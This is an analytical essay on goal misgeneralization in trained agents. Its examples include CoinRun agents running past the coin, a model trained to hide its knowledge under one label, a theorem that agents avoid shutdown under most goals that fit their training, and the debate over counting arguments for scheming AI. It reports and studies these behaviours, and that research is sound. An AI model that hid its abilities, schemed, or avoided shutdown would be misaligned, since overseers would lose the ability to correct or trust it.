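Some of the clearest evidence that a model can keep an ability but stop showing it comes from a model deliberately trained to fail. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as two characters. "Alice" answers science questions correctly when they are labelled A and refuses the same questions when they are labelled B. "Bob" does the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about half the time and got 40 per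 cent of the questions right under both labels.

They then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer almost always as Alice. On the same questions, its accuracy rose to 63 per cent under label A and fell to zero under label B. Rewarding it under label B instead made it answer as Bob and reversed the result. In another version, the unhelpful character didn't refuse but gave the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. The same pattern appeared.

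Barzdukas and colleagues don't claim that ordinary models contain an Alice and a Bob. Their simplified mathematics is useful anyway, because it shows how correct rewards can leave behaviour elsewhere unconstrained. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i on the training questions. The average reward of the whole mixture is

J = Σ w_i r_i

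Each weight is proportional to e to the power η_i, where η_i is a number that training adjusts. Moving in the direction that raises J fastest changes each of these numbers at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − J)

Policies that get less reward than the best ones gradually disappear. What a policy would do on questions outside training doesn't affect this, because r_i is an average over training questions only.

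If two policies tie for the highest reward, the factor r_i − J is the same for both, so the one with the larger weight w_i grows faster and its lead keeps increasing. If one of these policies gets the coin and the other runs to the end of the level, the one that was more common at the start ends up more common, even though both earn the same reward.

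## Which goal a historical theory gives the agent

A trained CoinRun agent runs past the coin, clears the remaining obstacles and stops at the right-hand wall. One observer might conclude that its goal was always to move right, and another that its goal was the coin and it failed to get it. They could agree about everything the agent did and every reward it received and still disagree about its goal, because they have different views of what makes something a goal.

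### How reward could give an agent a goal

If an agent has a goal, there is a standard by which its actions go well or badly. Butlin points out that a glacier has no such standard. A heart has one, since it can fail to do what it is for, but a heart is not an agent. Butlin thinks an agent's standard comes from a special kind of learning history, a view he reaches by revising a theory of Fred Dretske's.

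Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to peck at them selectively. A state of its visual system goes with red pellets, and the state now causes pecking partly because it goes with them. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet would then be an agent too, since a pattern of activity in the network came to cause the output "panda" because it went with pictures of pandas. He therefore adds a requirement about how the system learned. On his view, an entity is an agent if and only if:

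1. It has come, at least partly by learning, to respond to different inputs with different outputs.
2. Information about how its outputs affect its later inputs influenced the process that led to this, and that process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

All agents in this sense have goals, and nothing else does. The agent doesn't have to represent its goal or plan how to reach it. For example, Butlin accepts that a system can be an agent if it learns by a simple method called Monte Carlo control. The system plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, averages these totals and prefers the actions with the higher averages. It stores no information about which state an action leads to. Butlin also says he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A CoinRun agent could therefore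 have a goal on his account even if nothing in its network represents that goal.

Butlin describes the goal of a reinforcement learner in general terms, as greater total reward over an episode, and doesn't discuss CoinRun. In CoinRun, only the coin earns reward, so getting more reward means getting the coin.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory identifies the outcome more directly. Of the many things a system brings about, he counts only its "task functions" as successes. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In addition, a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilised the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. When a macaque reaches for a grape, both moving its arm and getting the grape help to explain why it keeps reaching, but getting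 the grape is the success because only that explains it directly.

### Why the goal would be the coin

Applied to CoinRun, these theories lead to a verdict in a few steps:

1. The agent runs right and clears obstacles because training preserved the weights that produce this behaviour.
2. Training preserved those weights because runs of this kind ended in reward.
3. The game gave reward for touching the coin and for nothing else.
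4. So touching the coin is the outcome that explains why the behaviour persisted, and it is the agent's goal.
5. Running right led to reward only by taking the agent to the coin, so it was a means.
6. This explanation requires the coin to be somewhere that running right will take the agent. That is a Normal condition, and it no longer holds when someone puts the coin off the agent's route.
7. An agent that runs past the coin therefore fails to achieve its goal outside Normal conditions. Its network still works as it did in training, so nothing is malfunctioning.

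Every rewarded run also took the agent to the wall, which someone might raise as an objection to the fourth step. We can answer it by checking what the game would have done in a single episode with the coin somewhere else. It would have given ten points for a coin halfway along the level and nothing for a bare wall. We can show that Sober's toy sorts balls by size in the same way, by changing the ball and leaving the toy as it is. The check is easier for the game than for the magnetic bacteria, because people wrote the reward rule and we can read it.

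The reward itself is harder to rule out as the goal. Touching the coin made the game award ten points, and those points caused the change in the weights, so the points are a more direct cause of the change than the coin is. Butlin's wording suggests that the goal is the points, while the macaque example suggests that it is the coin. If a fault made the game award points for touching the wall, the agent could get the points without the coin. In the published tests, the agent missed the reward whenever it missed the coin, so it failed whichever of the two was its goal.

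The sixth step does not mention the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is halfway along, on ground the agent is about to cross, the agent gets it in much the same way as before. The level is new, but the Normal condition still holds, as it does for bees in a rooftop garden. Armstrong and colleagues' agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels with a randomly placed coin, and in many of those levels the coin was presumably on the agent's path.

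Shea's robustness requirement makes the verdict less secure. In training, the agent got the coin under a wide range of conditions, across 100,000 different levels, but the coin's position never varied. On his theory, robustness comes in degrees, and a less robust outcome has less explanatory value. Getting the coin seems to count as robust, but only weakly. Reaching the wall is much more robust, though the agent was never rewarded for reaching the wall itself.

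*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether any such goal would be the agent's own. It treats reinforcement learning as a form of selection, but argues that an AI system has no intrinsic values because it doesn't produce its own components or have to keep itself alive. On this view, the system's goals are at best subordinate to those of its users, and training gives it "acquired preferences". Butlin could accept this, because he calls his subject minimal agency and needs only a standard for the system's outputs that comes from its history.

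### The same answer from two kinds of language model

It can be hard to tell from a language model's text what task the model is performing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's idea to this problem. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while few people hear the news. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people are still writing "Warsaw".

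Williams looks to the model's training to decide between these tasks. The first phase, training on next words, would never penalise a continuation for being false if it was also the most probable one, so it stabilises the production of probable text. In fine-tuning, people may rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, and a false answer can get a low rating because it is false. A model with this second kind of training can therefore have the task of giving true answers, and for that model "Warsaw" would be a failure. (Butlin would say that the first model has no goal at all, since its outputs in training didn't affect its later inputs. He could still accept that its weights have functions.)

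This affects how researchers should score an experiment. Chen and colleagues (2023) studied two language models and altered the internal states that seemed to encode where cities are. When they pushed these states away from the correct locations, the models became worse at identifying which country a city is in. Williams points out that both models had received only the first kind of training. By the standard of that training, Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the models' answers were rather than whether they were true.

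CoinRun rewards every coin and nothing else, but a human rater can approve of a false answer that sounds confident. If raters did this often, their approval would explain the model's habits better than the truth of its answers would, and some false answers would count as successes under the historical theory.

The theory's answer is clearer for the models that learned to choose option A because the correct answer had always been in that position. If the correct answer to one of the training questions had been D, choosing A would have earned no reward. Training therefore stabilised choosing the correct option, and choosing A was a means of doing so that stopped working once the researchers shuffled the options.

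### Why the goal might be moving right

Karen Neander's approach may give a different answer, because on her view selection can't have favoured a mechanism for responding to something that never affected it. CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin when it was moved to random places. If the sight of the coin had no effect on the network in training either, training can't have favoured the network for responding to coins, only for responding to the ground and the monsters in ways that kept the agent moving right.

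Neander's theory is about what perceptual states represent, so this isn't a claim about goals. Someone could accept it and still hold that the coin is the goal, just as a person can follow signs to a town that is out of sight. But a theorist who wanted the agent's goal to be something its network responds to would have a reason to say that the goal is moving right. The answer could also vary between agents. Some of the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, and training could have favoured a response to the coin in those agents.

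A behavioural reading leads more directly to the goal of moving right. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses the term "behavioral objective" for the goal that an agent appears to be optimising in the new environment. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, quote a more general definition from MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that it optimises for that goal. "Get the coin" and "move right" predicted the agent's behaviour equally well in training, but only "move right" also predicts what it does when the coin is somewhere else.

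*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similar view, on which an AI system is more of an agent the more it adapts its behaviour *as if* it had beliefs and goals. The CoinRun agent adapts to a new arrangement of monsters, but not to a new position of the coin. The paper adds that some narrow systems may adapt to achieve their goals only in limited environments. The agent's skilful running in the test levels would be unexplained if we applied this point to it and said that it pursued the coin in its training levels and nothing elsewhere.

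| **Reading** | **What identifies the goal** | **Goal in CoinRun** | **Running past the coin** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (Butlin, Shea) | The outcome that reward stabilised | Getting the coin | A failure outside Normal conditions |
| Producer-based (extending Neander) | What the network responds to, and how | Possibly moving right | Possibly a success |
| Behavioural | What best predicts the agent's conduct | Moving right | A success |

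None of these readings implies that the agent's goal changed between training and testing. Its weights were frozen, and only the coin had moved. When Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent appears to optimise a different reward, they mean different from the one the engineers used. On the behavioural reading, the agent's goal was always to move right. On the historical reading, it was always to reach the coin, which the agent often failed to do in the new levels.

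Millikan's treatment of the hoverfly suggests a way to combine these descriptions. When a male's turning rule leads him away from an unusually slow female, he follows his proximal rule but breaks his distal one, and both are purposes of his. Likewise, the agent could have two purposes, moving right as a means and getting the coin as an end. The remaining disagreement is about which purpose to call the goal, which depends partly on what we want to use the word for.

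The historical reading is harder to apply when the engineers change the reward during training. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one object and then another, and the agents kept some preference for the features of the first. Such an agent may have two goals if all of its training counts, but it has only one if just the recent training counts, and then the leftover preference doesn't reflect a goal. Theorists would have to decide how much of an agent's past is relevant, as they do with the penguin's flipper.

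### Evaluating conduct and predicting it

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to run the CoinRun agent on new levels. If she relied on its historical goal, which is the coin, she would expect it to turn back for coins it had passed, which it generally doesn't do. The historical goal is also the same for every agent trained with the same rewards, whatever each learned. Armstrong and colleagues trained one agent that ran on to the wall and another, by a different method, that would turn back for the coin. On the historical reading, both have the goal of getting the coin.

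A goal attribution that predicts nothing about an agent's behaviour in deployment looks useless for safety. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows why engineers need such predictions. An agent might plan with two learned components, a transition model that predicts what its actions will do and a reward model that scores the results. If the transition model is poor, the agent blunders in new settings, and improving that model should help. But if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model could make things worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. If the reward model scored keys too highly, for instance, better planning would get the agent more keys it had no use for. An engineer who knew only that the agent's historical goal was to open chests would have no warning of this.

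In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a similar complaint about functions in general. Ramana accepts that evolution explains how something as unlikely as a heart came to exist. But he calls this a distraction from a question he thinks matters more for AI alignment, which is what about the thing itself gives it a function. The philosopher Rosa Cao likewise notes that historical accounts base representation on a system's past as well as its present workings, and that this fits poorly with what cognitive scientists do.

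Butlin's view that a copy trained on labelled examples would have no goals strengthens the complaint. The CoinRun agent and its copy would both run to the wall, and someone worried about where they would run could ignore which of them had goals.

The usual defence of historical theories is that they explain why a trait exists and set a standard for evaluating it, and were never meant to predict behaviour. A reader's comment on the dialogue distinguishes the "engineer's 'should'", which is about what a thing is for, from the "strategist's 'should'", which is about what to expect from it. The agent should get the coin in the first sense and run past it in the second. These claims are compatible, just as a parent can think a toddler shouldn't spill the milk and still expect it to happen.

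Evaluation needs a standard. If moving right were the only goal, the agent would perform excellently in the new levels, and there would be no reason to call its behavior *mis*generalization. But the standard could come from the designers, who wanted an agent that gets coins, which this one fails to do in the new levels. A defender of the historical theory therefore has to show that an agent's history contributes something to the evaluation that its designers' intentions don't.

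What training rewards differs from what the designers wanted when they reward the wrong thing. For example, InstructGPT's raters may have rewarded answers like its advice on robbing a grocery store. If they did, the advice succeeded by the standard of the model's training but failed by the standard of what its designers presumably wanted, and the ratings need to change. If the raters approved only of harmless answers, the advice failed by both standards, and changing the ratings would not fix the problem. Comparing the two standards therefore helps to locate the fault. But engineers could make this comparison from the record of ratings without saying that the model had a goal, so that part of the theory seems optional for their purposes.

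The historical goal does help predict the agent's behaviour if the agent is still learning. If the CoinRun agent continued to train on levels with the coin in random places, it would earn more points by getting more coins, and its behaviour would tend to change in that direction. "Move right" describes its behaviour on the first of those levels but is a poor guide to its behaviour after many thousands of them.

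### Whether goals depend on the interpreter

So far, both sides have assumed that there is a fact about which goal the agent has, at least once we settle what "goal" means. In the dialogue, Steve describes a view he associates with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which nothing *really* has a function, and some descriptions are more apt than others only because they help us predict more. Rajcic and Søgaard defend a similar position about AI systems. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone is using to describe it.

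One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to cheese. Its goal might be to get this piece of cheese or any cheese, and to eat it now or secure it for later. Each added detail produces another possible goal, and the mouse's run fits many of them. The CoinRun agent's behaviour likewise fits "move right", "reach the wall" and "get to the end of the level".

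They also describe cases where a behavioural measure gives odd results. If there is no cheese in the maze, no route is better than any other for getting it, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. MacDermott and colleagues have a rule that a system can't be directed at something it has no power to affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply with a maze that has a black hole in place of the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, and whether it counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we set up the model.

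Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. This is weak evidence about the CoinRun agent. The failure may be due to the classifiers, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept, and the small networks only sorted data points, so on Butlin's account they had no goals.

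Another of their examples fits the historical reading well. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They use it to argue that the environment can partly define an agent's goal. If so, the coin could be the CoinRun agent's goal even though its network largely ignores coins.

John suggests a more objective test in the dialogue. By this test, data is well modelled as having been optimised for an objective if the shortest program that would produce it maximises that objective, and every other kind of program would have to be much longer. His example is the weights of a network trained to play Go. However, the test could give two answers for CoinRun. A short description of the agent's weights would probably include the fact that training rewarded it for coins, while a short description of its routes through the new levels would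 refer only to the right-hand wall. The result depends on what we describe, which is close to what Rajcic and Søgaard claim.

They discuss only measures based on behaviour or on a system's internal states, not on its training history. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident about training histories, and think that optimisation creates "a clear sense of a goal" and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. In CoinRun, the game gave ten points for the coin and none for the wall. That fact doesn't depend on any interpreter, although an interpreter can still decide whether to call the coin the agent's goal.

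Other training records do less to determine the agent's goal. If an agent has earned rewards only for yellow lines, nothing in its history makes choosing a yellow gem over a red line a success or a failure.

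## Does training leave behaviour in deployment open?

In training, a CoinRun agent that wants coins and one that wants to reach the right-hand wall would earn exactly the same rewards. Cases like this suggest a general argument about trained systems:

1. A trained system learns a goal that fits its training record, meaning that what it did in training was the best way to pursue that goal.
2. Many goals fit the record, and they call for different behaviour in situations outside it.
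3. Nothing except fit with the record selects among these goals.
4. So training leaves the system's behaviour in deployment unconstrained.

"Goal" here means whatever the system acts to bring about. The word has a different meaning in the historical reading, where the agent's goal is the coin even while the agent runs past it.

### The goals that fit a training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make the first two premises precise in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state it visited in training. For CoinRun, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level.

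Krakovna and Kramar argue that any list in the set stays in the set when we shuffle the numbers it gives to unvisited states, because those numbers had no effect on the rewards in training.

Suppose an agent is trained only on choices between a room with a coin and an empty room, and it learns to choose the coin. A goal fits this training if it assigns the coin room a number at least as high as the empty room's. Someone then puts the agent in a hallway that leads to three places it has never visited: an off switch, a red room and a blue room. One goal that fits the training assigns 10 to the coin room, 0 to the empty room, 20 to the switch, 1 to the red room and 0 to the blue room. The last three numbers can be assigned to the three new places in six ways, and all six resulting goals fit the training equally well.

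Using the switch ends the episode, so the agent collects that number only once. But it can stay in a coloured room and collect the room's number at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room with the number r is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = 10r.

| **Off switch** | **Red room** | **Blue room** | **Best choice in the hallway** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | Switch off (20, against 10 for red) |
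| 20 | 0 | 1 | Switch off (20, against 10 for blue) |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Red room (200) |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | Red room (200) |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | Blue room (200) |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | Blue room (200) |

The training record is the same in every row, but each of the three places is the best choice in two of them.

Shuffling needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't list, which is that the agent could not have reached the unvisited states from the ones it visited. Only then can a goal assign any numbers to the unvisited states. Suppose a third door had led from the agent's starting point in training to the red room, and the agent had never tried it. A goal that gave the red room 20 would have made that door a better choice than the coin, so this goal would not be in the set. CoinRun meets the condition because nothing the agent does can move the coin. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent doesn't, since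 it could empty a grid full of trees by chopping.

Training also rarely produces an exactly optimal agent. If the coin were away from the wall in one training level out of a million, an agent that always ran to the wall would lose almost no reward on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training only approximately maximises average reward. So a system may learn a goal slightly outside the training-compatible set, which makes the first premise too strict but widens the range of goals to which the second applies.

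### A theorem about shutdown

The agent avoids the off switch under four of the six goals in the table. Krakovna and Kramar prove a more general result for an agent in a state that it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Let n be the number of places that it can reach from there and keep returning to, often enough for the discounted visits to total more than one. Then the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the training-compatible set. With two such places the share is at least two thirds, and with a hundred it is over 99 per cent.

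The proof works by swapping numbers. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, it must give the shutdown state a higher number than any of the n places. Swapping that number with the number for one of these places produces a goal under which the agent does better by going there and returning repeatedly. There are n such swaps, so every goal that favours shutdown has n partners that don't, and no two goals that favour shutdown share a partner. In the table, the partners of the first row are the third and the sixth.

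Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, the numbers of states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is high. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. This holds in CoinRun, where a level with a misplaced coin never turns into a normal one, but it wouldn't hold for an assistant that receives one strange request among many familiar ones.

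The remaining assumption is that training picks a goal from the set at random, with every goal equally likely. This is the argument's third premise in numerical form. Without it, the theorem shows how many of the goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but not how likely an agent is to learn one of them.

### When training cannot tell two goals apart

A 2026 result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not use probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. If every training label is right, a model that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two would give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

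The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. A second goal diverges substantially from the intended goal if, on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly by the intended one. The lemma is that training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, and if training may produce any agent that is optimal in training.

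The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. This agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so training may produce it. But it does very badly by the intended goal on the distribution where the two goals diverge.

Correct feedback is therefore not enough for a guarantee. But the lemma depends on what developers know. The paper calls a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Developers who learned more about their training algorithm might be able to rule one out, and the lemma would then no longer apply. The lemma also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the bad agent.

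Imperfect labels can remove the ambiguity by favouring the wrong behaviour. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, copying the engineer scores higher than being right, and the paper proves that every fully capable agent will copy the engineer.

### What else selects among solutions

Infinitely many curves pass through three dots in a row, but someone joining them with a ruler will draw only the straight line. In training, inductive bias acts like the ruler. It can come from the design of the network, the training algorithm, or additions such as weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Networks that fit the same data should agree on new inputs if this bias is strong and always the same, and disagree if it is weak or depends on chance. Researchers can test which is the case by training several networks that differ only in their random seed,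 the number that determines details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can behave differently in deployment, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. The journal version, by D'Amour and colleagues (2022), gives examples from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of patients' risks from their health records.

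Later work shows that the problem persists. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates how much more evidence medical imaging researchers need to say that one model beats another once they allow for variation between seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that training many networks and keeping the best can fail. The paper measures how often one can prove that no small change to an image would alter a network's answer. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, but for the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between results on the two test sets was as low as 31.1 per cent. A network that looked best on the first set could therefore be ordinary on the second.

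The design of a network can also determine what it does in new situations. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares two kinds of network on a task of pushing an object into position, with some orientations missing from training. One kind is built so that turning the input always turns the output in the same way, and the other is an ordinary network. The researchers trained five of each, with different seeds and data. The ordinary networks' errors were between 4.5 and 15.2 degrees larger at the missing orientations than at familiar ones. Four of the five networks with the special structure did slightly better at the missing orientations, and the fifth's error grew by no more than 0.3 degrees. The designers could build this in because they knew in advance that orientation shouldn't matter, but nobody knows how to build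 in "care about coins" in the same way.

### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show how mixed the results can be when the experimenters don't determine the outcome in advance. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to sort strings of brackets into two classes. Every training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had different numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. The string )( separates the two rules, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

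All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The networks fell into distinct groups, and many either counted the brackets or checked their nesting. Single-layer networks never learned to check the nesting. Those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on their settings and seed. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to check the nesting but three-layer networks more likely to count. So neither rule is easier for every network to learn.

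A third group accepted any new string that began with an opening bracket, even though this rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong. The networks didn't use the rule on familiar strings, or they would have scored badly. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training, and that later training suppressed it only where it caused mistakes. All of these networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay.

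This group is a problem for the first premise as well as the third. One can keep the first premise by saying that these networks learned a single rule with two parts, one for familiar strings and one for all others. That rule fits the record, but it is as much of a patchwork as Millikan's quoverfly rule. Anyone who expected the networks to carry a sensible rule over from training would have been wrong.

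### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young tried to calculate their maze agents' preferences from the list of objects the agents had been trained to reach. Their method assigns a weight to each feature, such as red or cross-shaped. In its simplest form, an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed level by increasing the weights of its features.

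Suppose the level is 4, all weights start at zero, and both features of an object learn equally fast. Each feature of the training object then changes by

(4 − current value of the object) / 2

Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, that object already has a value of 2 because of its shape. It needs only 2 more to reach 4, so black gets 1 and cross rises to 3. Red keeps its 2. The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at only 4, although the black cross was its most recent goal. If the agent had trained on the black cross first, red would have ended with 1 and black with 2.

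The full method also allows for agents learning some features faster than others, and for training on one feature affecting the weight of another. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 numbers to 298 agents, each with 4.8 million adjustable parameters. When they fitted the method only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on.

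These results are strong evidence against the third premise, at least for small maze agents, because the agents' choices outside training followed a regular pattern based on their training history. But Brown and Young had to test many agents outside training to identify the pattern, and they used one kind of network and one seed per training history.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Some people argue that behaviour in deployment is not only open but likely to be bad, because there are more ways to behave badly than well. Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument like this in a report on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for its own ends. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward in training, since behaving well there would help it pursue that goal later, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs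 a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has the same form, with goals that lead a system to avoid shutdown in place of schemers.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody that reaches a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore more networks that memorise, and we should expect training to produce those. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions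 give the right answer to all 992. Hardly any of these functions get even half of the other sums right, yet networks trained on this task learn to answer new sums.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks got nearly everything right in training but less than 53 per cent right on the test, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training avoided these solutions, which were often close by, and reached 98.5 per cent on the test. So training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the training data.

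They blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The answer then depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with an old puzzle by Bertrand. We draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a random straight line across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

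In comments on Belrose and Pope's post, defenders of counting reply that the two should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. A simple function leaves much of the network free to vary, so more settings compute it. Counting settings would then predict that networks generalise, and the parody would fail. But this reply relies mostly on simplicity, and one commenter asks what counting still contributes. It is also unclear what "simple" means for a network. Belrose would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

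Another defence is that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of listing them. In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author replies with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet most real animals that intelligent have legs, because natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence, but thinks the evidence is weaker the less the method of counting resembles how developers actually train systems.

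Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more compelling, while admitting that it is "not especially principled". On this version, there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some account of why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope think this fails too, since one could have said the same about memorising. A defender could answer that it *was* reasonable to worry about memorising until tests removed the worry, and that scheming needs to be tested too.

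The success of networks on new data is good evidence against treating all the rows of the hallway table as equally likely. It is much weaker evidence about which of two orderly goals a system will learn. A CoinRun agent that runs to the wall in a level it has never seen has generalised well, but it is pursuing the wrong goal. A bias towards simple solutions could even make this more likely, since moving right may well be easier to learn than finding a coin.

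Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is a hidden goal. They think Fodor was wrong to suppose that a frog must have one precise target for selection to identify. Like Dennett, they treat talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and they argue that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. On this view, we would not need to choose between descriptions of the frog. But a developer would still have to find out what a system does in likely situations that its training left out, and Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns would determine its behaviour there.

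### What the finished weights settle

Calling behaviour in deployment "unconstrained" could mean that the training record doesn't entail it. That is true of the bracket networks, since some of them learned different rules from the same kind of data. But the record constrains behaviour much more when combined with facts about the network and its training algorithm. For the networks that treat every orientation alike, those facts and the training data together determine much of how they handle unfamiliar orientations.

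If a system's weights are frozen, its behaviour isn't open in the sense that there is no fact yet about what it will do. The weights and the input together determine the output, or the probability of each output if the system chooses partly at random. For example, whether a bracket network will accept a closing bracket followed by an opening one is settled before anyone shows it that string. Evidence that training could have produced a different network doesn't make this network's behaviour less definite.

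"Open" could also mean that we can't predict the behaviour, which depends on what we know and can measure. The simplest way to predict it is to run the system on the new input, but we have to think of that input in advance. Li and colleagues tried to predict behaviour by looking inside the networks while they processed familiar strings. Some networks had attention heads (components that determine which parts of the input the network draws on) that reliably distinguished the positions where too many brackets had closed. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to check the nesting on the new strings.

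Li and colleagues tested whether these heads were doing the checking by forcing all the heads in a network to attend evenly to everything. Networks with one type of head became worse at checking the nesting, as expected, but those with the more common type became better, so these heads had been interfering with the rule that they helped to predict. Forcing even attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a test on familiar strings alone would have given little sign of how much the heads mattered elsewhere.

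The method worked because Li and colleagues had hundreds of similar networks to compare and knew which rules to look for. They warn that both conditions may fail for real-world models. A developer with one large system would have to make the prediction without similar networks to compare, and might not have thought of the rule the system will follow.

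## What changes when training covers more conditions

Developers who can't predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar kind of situation can try adding some situations of that kind to its training. For a CoinRun agent, this would mean adding levels where the coin isn't at the right-hand end. This approach is practical only if what the system learns from the added situations carries over to others, because nobody could anticipate every situation it will meet.

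We can't tell from the training record alone how far a lesson will generalize. Suppose a developer adds one level with the coin on a high ledge, off the agent's usual route. "Move right" no longer fits the record, because it earns nothing in that level. "Get the coin" fits, but so does "move right, except in the level with the high ledge, where you climb". This rule looks like Millikan's quoverfly rule, but her surplus test doesn't rule it out as easily, because the exception did earn a reward. One could still prefer "get the coin" because Millikan wants a single explanation for most of the successes. But which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, so we need experiments to find out.

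### Where the added cases lie

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. The agents became much better at going for the coin with random placement in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and higher percentages helped more. Although 2 per cent of a 100,000-level training set is still 2,000 levels, the agents also did better in test levels with other layouts, so they had learned more than what to do in those 2,000.

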